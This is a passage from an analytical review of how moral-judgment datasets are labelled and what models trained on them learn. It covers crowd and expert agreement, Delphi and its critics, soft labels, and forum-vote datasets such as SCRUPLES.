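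Amateurs and experts agreed much more on posts where the amateurs were unanimous, with a kappa of 0.70. The unanimous labels also contained almost exactly as much hate speech as the experts' labels. Waseem suggests having experts concentrate on the posts that divide amateurs. This would save most of the experts' time if amateurs are usually unanimous, but the paper doesn't report how often they were. Posts with unanimous labels are probably easier for everyone to label, so a classifier trained only on them may do badly on the rest.

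Experts could skip posts they weren't sure about, and Waseem showed the amateurs only the posts that experts had labelled. The comparison therefore leaves out the posts that experts found hardest, which favours agreement. Waseem also describes giving the experts a list of tests for racism and sexism, but doesn't say whether the amateurs received it. If they didn't, some of the disagreement between the two groups may come from different instructions rather than different expertise.

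*How Crowd Worker Factors Influence* (2023), a study of 109 people who labelled sexist posts on Twitter, found that annotators' politics, personality and sexist attitudes, among other traits, affected both their agreement with expert labels and how many posts they labelled as hate speech. Errors that follow from attitudes are systematic, so two crowds recruited in different ways could give different majority labels.

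Waseem then trained classifiers on each set of labels. The F1 scores below are averaged over the four labels, weighted by how common each one is.

| | Amateur labels | Expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 70.8 | 77.8 |
| Classifier with all features | 86.4 | 90.8 |

Waseem concludes that systems trained on expert labels do better, but much of their apparent advantage comes from the experts choosing "neither" more often. Each classifier was tested on labels from the same group that labeled its training data, so the two columns use different reference labels. The baseline, which is the score from always answering "neither", is therefore 7 points higher with expert labels. The classifier closes 53% of the distance between the baseline and a perfect score with amateur labels, and 58% with expert labels.

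Waseem doesn't report how well the classifier trained on amateur labels predicts the experts' labels, which a developer would want to know. The paper links to the dataset, so it may be possible to calculate that score. Studies that train the same model on crowd labels and on expert labels seem to be rare, and this one covers racism and sexism rather than moral judgment in general. Neither this experiment nor the relabelling of ETHICS shows how much accuracy a moral classifier loses when it is trained on crowd labels instead of expert labels.

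### Experience with a definition

An expert may simply be someone who knows the labelling scheme well. *The Moralization Corpus* (Becker, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) studies moralizations in German, meaning texts that use moral values to support a demand. One of its examples is "We should all stop eating meat because it causes unnecessary suffering to animals". A neutral report on child poverty isn't a moralization, even though it mentions a moral issue.

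Becker and colleagues gave 150 passages to five annotators with the same detailed instructions. One was the project's leader, two were doctoral researchers with over a year on the project, and two were student assistants with a few months. The three experienced annotators labelled an average of 38% of the passages as moralizations, while the students labelled 23–24%. The experienced annotators also agreed with each other more than the students did. Becker and colleagues think the students used an everyday idea of moralizing, which is narrower than the project's definition.

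In the hate-speech study, by contrast, experts applied the label less often than the crowd did. A developer can't correct crowd labels with a general rule such as "crowds exaggerate", because the direction of the error depends on how the everyday concept differs from the official one.

Even the experienced annotators marked fewer passages as moralizations than the corpus did, which counted 73 of the 150 (49%) after several rounds of review. One careful reading by an expert may therefore miss cases that discussion and a second look would find. The experienced annotators' higher agreement is also partly to be expected, because they had worked on the same definition together. That makes them good judges of whether a passage fits the definition, but it doesn't show that the definition is good. The task was also to recognise moral argument, which is easier to define than right and wrong.

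Labels can also come from a benchmark's creators, who know the scheme best. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had three annotators check the labels on 229 short descriptions of moral and immoral acts. Each label named the main moral concern at stake: care, fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity. The researchers don't say who assigned the original labels. Those labels matched the annotators' majority on 198 acts (86.5%), a lower rate than the 92.1% agreement between any two annotators.

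Some of the original labels look odd. For example, dumping toxic waste in a neighbourhood's water supply and causing widespread illness and birth defects is labelled sanctity, although harm to the residents seems at least as important. A language model had separately rated how good or bad each act was on a five-point scale, and its ratings matched the annotators' median on 207 acts (90.4%). These results show that benchmark labels need the same independent check as crowd labels, but not that the model was the better labeller, because rating acts may be easier than sorting them by concern.

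### Are ethicists reliable judges?

Philosophers have good reason to doubt that expert labels should be the standard we have used them as so far. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, showed moral scenarios in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. The order shouldn't affect what is right, but it changed the philosophers' judgments about as much as the other groups'.

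In two scenarios, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone intervenes. In Switch, someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, someone can stop it by pushing a person into its path. Schwitzgebel reports in a 2015 blog post that 54% of the philosophers who read Switch first rated the two actions as equivalent, a lower share than among those who read Push first. Later, 62% of the Switch-first group endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which says roughly that causing harm as a means to a good end is worse than causing it as a side effect. The order seems to have influenced which principle they accepted. Philosophers who specialised in ethics were no more consistent than the rest.

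More thought didn't help much either. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to consider different versions of the scenario, but order and wording affected their judgments just as much. Later studies have confirmed the findings, according to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. Schwitzgebel and Cushman call results like these a prima facie challenge to optimistic views of philosophical expertise.

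The comparison groups were just as easily swayed, so these results don't favour the crowd. They do suggest that, for puzzle cases like these, an ethicist's answer may be no more stable than a cheaper one. Order effects are fairly easy to deal with, because the errors mostly cancel out across annotators if each one sees the cases in a different random order. Wording is a bigger problem, because every annotator reads the same description and may lean the same way.

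Experts also disagree with each other. Waseem and Hovy had already labelled some of the posts in Waseem's study themselves for an earlier project. The average kappa between those labels and the new ones, from activists and amateurs alike, was 0.14. Waseem and Hovy had found hate speech in only 96 of the 2,876 shared posts, so about 90 disagreements, or 3% of the posts, could produce a kappa that low. Still, a developer's choice of which set to use as the gold standard would change which of those 96 posts counted as hateful.

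Defenders of expert labels can reply that most labelling doesn't depend on intuitions about trolley problems. Annotators usually have to apply a definition consistently and notice when a description leaves out something important, and training seems more useful for these tasks than for judging trolley problems. The experienced annotators of German texts were more consistent than the students, and the two philosophers found dozens of ETHICS items that were missing context or tested something other than ethics. Anyone can check the philosophers' findings without trusting their moral intuitions, for example by reading an item to see whether it is about physical impossibility.

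I find this reply convincing for writing questions and guidelines, but less so for answering the questions once they are clear.

Ordinary annotators can also do some of this labelling if they have detailed guidelines. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, annotators with such guidelines agreed with one another far more often, and the labelling did not require an ethicist.

Letting crowd workers mark doubtful cases may also help. The annotators who checked the 229 acts could mark a case as ambiguous. For 33 acts, at least one annotator did so when rating how good or bad the act was. On the remaining 196, agreement with the language model's ratings rose from 90.4% to 93.9%. A developer could give crowd workers the same option and send only the marked cases to an expert.

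### Learning from cases on which ethicists agree

Another way to handle disagreement among experts is to use only the cases they agree on. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that learns ethical principles this way. Each training case compares two actions. An ethicist lists the relevant duties and scores how far each action satisfies or violates them, and the program subtracts the worse action's scores from the better one's.

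In one case, a car keeps drifting out of its lane although nothing is in the way, and the right answer is for the automated system to take over. Taking over scores 1 for staying in lane and −1 for respecting the driver's autonomy, while leaving the driver in control scores −1 and 1. Taking over is therefore ahead by 2 on staying in lane and behind by 2 on autonomy. In another case, the driver changes lanes to avoid an object, and the right answer is to leave the driver in control. The two actions differ only on autonomy, where leaving the driver in control is ahead by 2.

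The program starts with a principle so loose that it ranks each action above the other, then tightens it until it gives the right answer in every case. After these two cases, the principle ranks an action higher if it is ahead by at least 1 on staying in lane, or if it is behind by no more than 1 on both staying in lane and autonomy. Six cases were enough to produce a principle for driving that also covers speeding, collisions and harm to people. Needing so few cases makes expert labels practical, but an ethicist has to do much more work on each case than a crowd worker who clicks "wrong".

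Anderson and Anderson tested the program on 28 dilemmas about driving, search and rescue, reminding patients to take medication, and patients who refuse treatment. Five ethicists answered all 28, and the program matched 123 of their 140 answers (88%). About 60% of the dilemmas were training cases. One of the ethicists worked on the project and agreed with the program every time; without that ethicist, the program matched 95 of 112 answers (85%).

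The program sided with the majority of the ethicists on every dilemma, including the new ones. It therefore matched 123 of their 140 answers, the most that any single set of answers could match. The other 12% reflects disagreement among the ethicists, even though the project had looked for cases with a consensus.

Anderson and Anderson argue that machines shouldn't make decisions on which ethicists disagree. This limit is reasonable for an automated driver, which can leave the human in control, but less helpful where someone has to decide anyway. The ethicists disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again to persuade a patient who has refused treatment, and the health worker can't wait for them to agree.

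## What does a model learn from a large collection of crowd judgments?

Delphi, a language model that predicts moral judgments, learned from 1.7 million items that its developers compiled from crowd workers' answers, whereas GenEth needed only six carefully scored cases to produce a principle for driving. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, describe how they built and tested Delphi. A user types a situation, and Delphi returns a short verdict. It returns "it's wrong" for "killing a bear" and "killing a bear to please a child", but "it's okay" for "killing a bear to save a child".

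### How crowd answers became 1.7 million items

Delphi's training set, the Commonsense Norm Bank, combines four existing datasets.

| Source | Items | What the crowd workers did |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 1.5 million | Wrote rules of thumb that pair an action with a judgment |
| Moral Stories | 144,000 | Wrote stories that contain a moral and an immoral action |
| Social Bias Frames | 28,000 | Marked whether social media posts were offensive |
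| ETHICS (short everyday scenarios only) | 21,000 | Wrote and checked clear-cut cases |

These datasets have different formats, so the researchers used templates to turn them all into questions and answers. One of their examples starts from the rule of thumb "it is kind to protect the feelings of others". The last two rows below use invented wording to show the other templates.

| Question | Answer | Where the answer comes from |
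|---|---|---|
| It is kind to protect the feelings of others | Yes, it is kind | The worker's judgment |
| It is rude to protect the feelings of others | No, it is kind | A heuristic reverses the judgment |
| Protecting the feelings of others | It is kind | The worker's judgment, reworded |
| Should I protect the feelings of others? | It is kind | The worker's judgment, reworded |

The label in the second row comes from a heuristic. The procedure replaces "kind" with "rude" and labels the new statement "no" without asking anyone about it. Most of these labels are probably right, because an act is rarely both kind and rude. But if the original rule is mistaken, the reversed one will contain the same mistake.

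The templates also make the dataset look larger than it is. Social Chemistry supplied 478,000 yes-or-no statements, so if every rule has one reversed partner, there are about 239,000 original rules. Each original rule can also yield the action alone, the action with its situation, and a question version of each, which makes six items including the rule and its reversal. That gives about 1.43 million items, close to the 1.5 million from this source. The extra versions teach the model to handle different wordings, but they don't average out one worker's mistake, as judgments from five more workers would.

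Two of the smaller sources use other kinds of weak label. In Moral Stories, an action counts as immoral because its writer set out to write an immoral action. In Social Bias Frames, workers judged whether a post was offensive. The conversion puts "saying" in front of the post and treats saying something offensive as bad. This combines a factual label with a rule, which made models too strict in the experiment with dress codes and school meals. It affects less than 2% of the Norm Bank, so it can't lower the overall score much, though it could matter for questions about offensive speech.

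### How well Delphi predicts the crowd

Jiang and colleagues built Delphi by training UNICORN, a model with 11 billion parameters that had already been trained to answer common-sense questions, on the Norm Bank. They report that Delphi matched crowd workers' labels on 92.8% of unseen examples.

The Delphi paper's methods section describes a slightly different test. Delphi answered 1,000 held-out examples, and an answer counted as correct if most of three workers found it plausible. This is more lenient than comparing the answer with an existing label, since a person could find both "it's okay" and "it's rude" plausible. The difference seems to matter little here, because training on the full dataset gave 93.2% in separate experiments on the amount of training data, which appear to compare answers with existing labels automatically. The automatic score counts "good" and "okay" as the same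 answer, though, so it mainly measures whether Delphi can tell which acts the crowd considers bad.

Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy after training on only 0.1% of the data, at most 1,700 items. Training on a thousand times as many items cut the error rate roughly in half, from 13.1% to 6.8%. Delphi must already have learned much of what it needed to predict the crowd's answers from its earlier training on text and common-sense questions. A developer with a small budget could get most of the accuracy from a small sample, and could perhaps afford better labels for it.

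The kind of training example also affected accuracy. Training on a mixture of plain actions, such as "speaking", and actions in context, such as "speaking loudly in a library", gave 89.7% accuracy, compared with 87.1% for training on plain actions alone, although the plain-action set was seven times larger. Some of the gain may come from the test items resembling the mixed training set, because they too came from the Norm Bank and many of them include context. Even so, asking workers about the same action in several contexts seems a better use of money than asking about many more plain actions.

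Newer general-purpose language models have weakened the case for special moral training. Delphi gave correct answers 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, 82.8% for GPT-3 with examples in its prompt, and 79.5% for GPT-4 without examples. Jiang and colleagues concluded that language models need explicit moral training data. In the study by Machidon and colleagues, however, three newer models matched the majority verdict on 88–89% of items from ETHICS. These figures can't be compared directly with Delphi's, because the items and the scoring differ, but they make a large advantage from special training unlikely.

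### Situations outside the Norm Bank

To test Delphi on new material, the researchers wrote 259 situations in which added context might change the verdict. Delphi's accuracy was 16.1 percentage points higher than GPT-3's. When context made people's judgment of an act better or worse, Delphi's verdict always moved in the same direction, and it moved by the right amount in 74.5% of cases. The perfect score for direction probably means the contexts were fairly clear. For example, Delphi labels ignoring a phone call from your parents as rude, but as okay if they abandoned you.

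Norm Bank training also helped Delphi with related tasks. After further training on 100 examples from each of several other parts of ETHICS, Delphi was more accurate than models given the same examples but no Norm Bank training. On two hate-speech datasets, it beat the best such model by 4.05 and 5.81 percentage points. Training on crowd judgments first can therefore help even when a developer wants a model to predict different labels.

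A model can do well on new cases simply because they resemble its training cases. In *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue that current training methods rely mainly on such resemblance, and that it is a poor guide to morality. They trained BERT, a small language model, to name the moral foundation, such as fairness or authority, at stake in a situation. The training set had 7,500 cases from either Social Chemistry or a collection of chatbot conversations.

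Accuracy was much higher on the training cases than on new ones. When the input was a rule of thumb, training accuracy approached 100% within a few passes through the data, but accuracy on new cases remained clearly lower. The gap was much smaller when BERT judged whether movie reviews were positive or negative. When the researchers reduced the task to two categories and increased the training set from 1,000 cases to 210,000, accuracy on new cases didn't improve for Social Chemistry and improved only slightly for the conversations.

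Liu and colleagues blame the mismatch between a situation's wording and its moral meaning. "Kicking a kid out of his birthday party" and "Not telling my mom I smoke weed" have almost no wording in common, but both have the label for subverting authority.

The labels could also be a cause. Many people would say the birthday party is about care or fairness. If annotators would often choose different foundations for the same situation, a model can memorise the labels it has seen but can't predict the next annotator's choice, however many examples it gets. Liu and colleagues' result therefore doesn't show whether the training method or the labels caused the problem. Delphi's training data also came mostly from Social Chemistry, and its accuracy rose steadily with more data, so a crowd's judgments of right and wrong seem easier to learn than the reasons behind them. But Delphi's underlying model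 was far larger than BERT, which may explain part of the difference.

The researchers then trained two larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, to give verdicts. For each new situation, they drew a random sample of training cases and split it into a more similar and a less similar half. The model favoured the verdicts of the more similar half for 97–99.8% of new situations. This supports the claim that the models rely on resemblance, but almost any accurate classifier would pass the test, including one that had learned to recognise the morally relevant similarities. A model that relies on resemblance may go wrong when a new situation looks like a familiar one but differs in a morally relevant detail.

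### Why agreement doesn't show that the crowd was right

Eating with the left hand is considered unclean and offensive in India and Sri Lanka, but Delphi's answer is "it is normal", which Jiang and colleagues count as an error. Many of the workers who labelled the Norm Bank would probably have given the same answer. A test scored against their labels would then have marked Delphi's answer as correct and an answer that reflected Indian custom as wrong.

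The same applies to any mistake or prejudice that the workers share, since the training and held-out labels come from the same population. The 92.8% is good evidence that Delphi can predict what these workers would say, but it provides no evidence about whether they were right, because the test compares their answers only with Delphi's.

To look for shared prejudice, Jiang and colleagues needed a reference label that didn't come from the crowd. They combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with each of 213 social identities, which gave 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Their rule was that everyone has every right, so any disagreement with a statement counts as an error.

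Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements, or about 105. The errors were concentrated in a few groups. The error rate was 6.07% for identities defined by wealth or class, including poor and homeless people, and zero for those defined by gender or sexual orientation. When the researchers wrote "should have the right" instead of "have the right", the overall error rate fell to 0.2%.

The effect of the wording suggests that some of the errors aren't prejudice. The statement that "people from North Korea have the right to" do something may be literally false under their government, so rejecting it might describe an injustice rather than endorse it. The 0.2% is probably the better estimate of how often Delphi denies that people ought to have equal rights. The remaining errors included errors on statements about homeless people. The test covers only explicit statements about rights, so it could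 easily miss a prejudice that affects verdicts on everyday behaviour.

### Whose judgments does Delphi match?

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the Norm Bank's labels come mainly from educated, white crowd workers in the United States. In *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) tested whose views the labels and the model reflect. They selected 300 situations from Social Chemistry, using information such as its controversy labels to find subjective ones. On a website for online experiments, 612 unpaid volunteers from around the world gave 11,294 ratings of how acceptable the behaviour was.

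The researchers averaged the ratings from each demographic group and calculated that average's correlation with the original Social Chemistry labels, with Delphi's output and with GPT-4's output. A correlation of 1 means two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The first five rows below group volunteers by the country where they had lived longest.

| Volunteers | Ratings | Social Chemistry | Delphi | GPT-4 |
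|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking countries | 8,289 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Confucian countries | 528 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Baltic countries | 140 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| African-Islamic countries | 316 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Latin American countries | 281 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Native English speakers | 7,338 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Non-native English speakers | 2,157 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

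Santy and colleagues conclude that the datasets and models align best with Western, white, college-educated and younger people. This pattern is plausible, since most of Social Chemistry's annotators were white, college-educated Americans, but unequal group sizes exaggerate some of the differences. Individual quirks largely cancelled out among volunteers from English-speaking countries, who gave about 28 ratings per situation, but not among Latin American volunteers, who gave about one.

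A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If a single rating has reliability ρ, the average of *k* ratings has reliability

*kρ*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*),

and noise multiplies the correlation by the square root of that number. Krippendorff's alpha among volunteers from English-speaking countries was 0.51, which can serve as an estimate of ρ. The multiplier is then 0.98 for 28 ratings and 0.71 for one. A group with exactly the same opinions but only one rating per situation would have a correlation with Social Chemistry of about 0.55 instead of 0.76. The African-Islamic figure of 0.54 is almost exactly what noise alone would produce, and the Latin American figure is only somewhat lower.

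The language comparison is more convincing. Non-native speakers gave about seven ratings per situation, enough for a correlation of about 0.73 if they had shared the native speakers' views, but the actual correlation was 0.62. Some of that gap could come from non-native speakers misreading the English rather than holding different moral views, but a system they used would serve them poorly in either case.

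Delphi also matched most groups less closely than its source labels did. For volunteers from English-speaking countries, the correlation was 0.76 with the source labels and 0.61 with Delphi, while GPT-4 reached 0.74 without Delphi's special training. Delphi's high score on the Norm Bank evidently depends on the many situations that are easier than these 300. A developer who replaced crowd workers with Delphi on subjective situations would lose a good deal of information even about the kind of people who supplied its labels.

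### Adding constraints

Jiang and colleagues tried two ways to correct Delphi's errors. For the first, they collected 78,131 questions from Delphi's public website, mostly about gender, race and other social identities. At least three workers checked Delphi's answer to each question and corrected it if necessary. The researchers then trained a new version, Delphi+, on the Norm Bank and the corrections. Its error rate on the human-rights statements was 0.7%, compared with 1.3% for Delphi. When the statements included "should", the error rate was 0.1%, compared with 0.2% for Delphi.

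The corrections also came from crowd workers, so the improvement didn't require better judges. The researchers had noticed where the model was weak and asked workers about those cases. This works when the crowd would give the right answer, but it can't fix a prejudice that the workers share.

The second system, Delphi-Hybrid, checks Delphi's verdict against rules. It splits a situation into parts, rephrases it, and asks Delphi about each version. It also applies ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill" and "do not cause pain". The resulting judgments may contradict one another, so the system chooses which ones to keep by maximising

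Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + Σᵢⱼ *x*ᵢⱼ.

Here *x*ᵢ is 1 if the system keeps judgment *i* and 0 if it discards it, and *w*ᵢ is that judgment's weight. For each contradictory pair, *x*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the system discards at least one of the two. Delphi's verdicts on the full situation and its rephrasings have a weight of 3, and everything else has a weight of 1. Discarding a verdict with a weight of 3 lowers the score by 3 points and raises it by 1 for each contradiction removed, so the score rises overall only if the verdict contradicts more than three of the remaining judgments. The final answer is the majority view among the judgments the system keeps.

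In the published example, Delphi on its own rates "mass genocide for greater good" as neutral. But it rates "mass genocide" as negative, as do several of the rules, and the hybrid's final answer is negative.

Delphi-Hybrid was 3.7 percentage points more accurate than Delphi on a set of difficult, morally charged questions from the public website, but 2.0 points less accurate on the Norm Bank. The 3.7-point gain probably overstates the hybrid's advantage, because the researchers chose questions that were hard for Delphi, and almost any different system would do better on those. The reference labels were the majority answers of five annotators, so the test shows that rules can bring the model closer to a crowd on unusual questions, but not whether they make it more correct than the crowd. The clearer benefit is that a developer can see which rule or part of the situation produced a verdict.

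### The critique and the reply

Talat and colleagues, who made the category-error charge described earlier, object to the whole project of predicting morality from crowd judgments. In a second paper, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022), they point out that even a perfect model would give the same distribution of answers as a poll of its labelers, taken when they labeled the data. Ethics changes through debate and dissent, so an average of existing opinions can't replace the process that revises them. In 1800, a perfect predictor of majority opinion would have labeled many practices acceptable that later argument discredited.

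They also doubt that all of Delphi's verdicts are moral ones. Delphi's answer to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is "it's bad", which is medical advice. Its answer is "you shouldn't" both for drinking coffee while pregnant and for drinking coffee as a Mormon, though the first is a health question and the second a religious rule.

For a developer, the most important objection from Talat and colleagues is that a program that gives moral verdicts is prescriptive even if its developers meant it only to be descriptive. In their earlier response to the Delphi preprint, they add that diverse opinions are valuable in a survey but tend to make a model contradict itself when it has to turn them into one set of verdicts. A model also can't take responsibility for a bad verdict, and a user can't argue with it as they could with a person.

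Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi predicts the judgments of particular people, which they don't necessarily endorse, and that it isn't ready to be an authority on everyday ethics. To defend mixing moral and other norms, they cite work in moral psychology that finds no coherent line between morality and social convention. That is a fair defence of including rules about funerals and phone calls, but it doesn't explain why the dataset includes an example about an allergy.

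The Delphi researchers justify their method by citing John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed collecting many people's judgments about particular cases and looking for the principles behind them. He later argued that ethics has to "work from both ends", with principles of justice sometimes overriding widely held beliefs. On this view, crowd judgments are a starting point, and Delphi+ and Delphi-Hybrid are early attempts to add such principles. The researchers also cite evidence from law, anthropology and psychology that moral systems have a lot in common across societies.

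By appealing to Rawls, Jiang and colleagues answer the charge that they treat the majority as infallible. But they also weaken one of their own arguments for learning from examples, that it reduces the influence of researchers' values, because someone has to choose the principles that override the crowd. They used Gert's rules and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and other researchers might choose differently. Their choices seem sensible, but a developer who follows this approach will need to defend the principles as well as the sample of workers.

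The descriptive defence is stronger for a research paper than for a public website. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021), the preprint that introduced Delphi, reported over four million queries to its online demo. Many users were probably testing or mocking Delphi, but some may have wanted advice, and "it's wrong" reads like advice. It would help to show what share of a named group would agree with each verdict.

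### When the model's verdict guides an agent

When another program acts on a model's verdict, a description of what people judge to be right also becomes a prescription. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021) tested this in 25 text-based adventure games, where a player types commands and reads what happens. These games often reward acts that would be wrong in real life, so an agent that tries only to maximise its score may learn to behave badly. The researchers marked which actions in the games were morally good or bad.

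The researchers then used a language model with some knowledge of ethics to steer CALM, one of the best game-playing agents at the time, away from immoral actions. The experiment used the language model's moral verdicts to influence what the agent did, and the researchers' own annotations of the same games to measure how morally it behaved. CALM behaved more morally with the model's guidance than without it, and made about as much progress in the games.

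This is better evidence than a held-out test on crowd labels, because the annotations are direct judgments about the situations the agent faced. A steering model is useful if it makes the agent avoid enough bad actions without blocking too many harmless ones, even if it doesn't match every human verdict. To measure how much the weak labels worsen the agent's behavior, a developer can run the agent a second time with the annotations as the guide. If the agent behaves almost equally well in both runs, better labels would add little in that setting. A large difference would justify paying for direct judgments of the situations the agent faces.

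## What is lost when disagreement is merged into one label?

Most of the crowd labels described so far record which answer won the vote, but not by how much. Suppose ten people judge each of two stories. In one, someone reads a friend's diary aloud at a party, and all ten say this was wrong. In the other, someone skips a cousin's wedding to save money, and six say this was wrong while four say it was fine. A majority vote labels both stories "wrong", so the training data doesn't show that people disagree about the wedding.

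Soft labels keep that information. Classifiers usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss,

−Σₖ *y*ₖ ln *q*ₖ,

where *y*ₖ is the target for answer *k* and *q*ₖ is the model's predicted probability. For the wedding story, a majority vote gives the hard target (1, 0), while a soft target gives (0.6, 0.4).

| Predicted probability of "wrong" | Loss with the hard target | Loss with the soft target |
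|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.85 |

With the hard target, the loss keeps falling as the model becomes more certain. With the soft target, the loss is lowest when the model predicts 0.60, and it is high when the model is nearly certain. The remaining loss of 0.67 comes from disagreement between people, so no model can remove it.

A model can still learn some uncertainty from majority labels if it sees many similar stories, because chance will give a few of them the opposite label, but that uncertainty won't match how much people disagree. If 60% of people would condemn each story and ten people vote on it, a majority votes "wrong" about 73% of the time, counting ties as half. With 100 voters, this rises to about 98%. Collecting more votes therefore makes majority labels a worse guide to how divided people are.

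### Votes on 32,766 anecdotes

In *SCRUPLES*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021) kept the votes for each verdict on an anecdote. They collected 626,714 judgments on 32,766 anecdotes from the Reddit forum that also supplied the long scenarios in ETHICS, but they counted each direct reply that gave a verdict as one vote instead of counting upvotes. A verdict could blame the anecdote's author, the other party, everybody or nobody, or ask for more information. An anecdote with 12 votes against its author, 6 against the other party and 2 for "nobody" would have the soft label (0.6, 0.3, 0, 0.1, 0), which gives each verdict's share of the votes in that order.

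Even a perfect model of the community's opinions would have some loss, because people disagree, which also limits accuracy. To estimate the lowest achievable loss, Lourie and colleagues imagined an oracle that knows what share of the community would choose each verdict. They used all the anecdotes to estimate how divided opinion usually is, updated that estimate with each anecdote's own votes, and averaged the oracle's loss over the shares that remained plausible. They did not use the observed shares directly because the median anecdote had only eight votes, and small panels overstate agreement.

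In a simplified version of the update with two answers, where every split is equally likely beforehand, a 10–0 vote gives the majority answer an expected share of 11/12, or 92%, and a 6–4 vote gives it 7/12, or 58%. In simulations where the researchers knew the oracle's true loss, their estimate of it was off by at most 1.1%.

They also built an easier test from about 10,000 pairs of short actions, such as telling a family to keep their toddler quiet in the library and putting parsley on a roommate's eggs. Five Mechanical Turk workers chose the less ethical action in each pair. The table shows the cross-entropy loss on test items for BERT and a related language model, RoBERTa.

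| | Anecdotes | Pairs of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 1.609 | 0.693 |
| BERT, majority labels | 1.086 | 0.606 |
| RoBERTa, majority labels | 1.046 | 0.577 |
| RoBERTa, all votes | 1.030 | 0.566 |
| Estimated best possible | 0.742 | 0.498 |

On the pairs, the best model covered 65% of the distance between guessing and the estimated optimum. The figure for anecdotes is 67%, but that is misleading because the verdicts aren't equally common. Voters blamed the other party 54.4% of the time and the author 29.8%. A model that ignored the story and always predicted the overall frequencies would have a loss of about 1.13. From that baseline, the best model covered only about a quarter of the distance to the optimum. Lourie and colleagues suspect that the models' errors came more from complicated stories than from basic moral judgments, and the much better results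 on short actions support this.

In a controlled comparison, switching from majority to soft labels lowered RoBERTa's loss on anecdotes from 1.043 to 1.027 and BERT's from 1.081 to 1.053. The gains may look small partly because the researchers adjusted every model's overall confidence before comparing them, which corrects some of the overconfidence that majority labels cause. Soft labels also made RoBERTa better at picking the most popular verdict, raising its F1 score from 0.278 to 0.346, but BERT's score fell slightly.

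The "all votes" model also separates two kinds of doubt. A prediction of 60% could mean that people are very likely split 60 to 40, or that they probably agree but it is unclear on which answer. The model outputs a positive number for each answer. The proportions of these numbers give the expected shares, and their total shows how certain those shares are. With outputs of 60 and 40, the predicted chance that two random voters agree is about 52%. With outputs of 0.6 and 0.4, the expected share is still 60%, but the chance of agreement is 76%. A developer might send the first case to a panel and collect more training data for the second.

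### What later work on the forum found

Later, Plepi, Neuendorf and colleagues (2022) tried to predict each commenter's verdict in *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization*. They used 210,000 verdicts from 13,000 commenters and represented each person by their other comments. Their best model was 86.1% accurate when the test posts also appeared in training with other people's verdicts, but accuracy on new posts was only 66.5–69.6%. About 71% of all verdicts were "not the asshole", so always giving that answer would have done at least as well on new posts.

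The 86% accuracy is also weak evidence of personalisation. Accuracy was almost the same, 86.0%, for commenters who were not in the training data, and a model given only an ID for each commenter reached 85.1%. Most of the accuracy evidently came from training on other people's judgments of the same post.

More personal information has helped only a little. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues, 2025) used nearly the same data to test which of a commenter's remarks about their own life are most useful. The best result on new posts was 71.4%, using the five comments most similar to the post. That is close to the score for always answering "not the asshole", although the F1 score of 62.6 shows that the model detected some of the less common verdicts.

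General-purpose language models also reproduce divided opinion poorly. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* compares GPT models with people on 1,618 dilemmas from the forum. The models' share of "acceptable" answers differed from the human share by 25 percentage points on average, and by about 34 points where people were almost evenly split. With about 32 human answers and 32 model answers per dilemma, chance alone would produce a difference of only about 10 points on an even split. On the almost evenly split dilemmas, even the best models often gave the same answer nearly every time, usually "acceptable".

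Forum votes may misrepresent opinion because commenters can read earlier verdicts. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, asked 2,159 people to judge two forum dilemmas each, then judge them again. Between the two rounds, some saw how the forum had voted. A judgment counted as weakened if the person changed the verdict or became less confident. This happened to 15.9% of judgments in the group that saw the split, compared with 5.3% in the group that saw no votes, and the more the forum disagreed with someone, the more likely their judgment was to weaken. If commenters react the same way, early votes pull later ones towards the majority, and the final shares understate how much people would disagree on their own.

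### Learning each annotator's pattern

Soft labels show what share of annotators held a minority view, but not which annotators held it. In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) instead trained a model to predict each annotator's label. Their only dataset was the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, in which 23 trained annotators marked which moral foundations 35,108 tweets expressed. The annotators were identifying moral language, not judging whether anyone acted wrongly.

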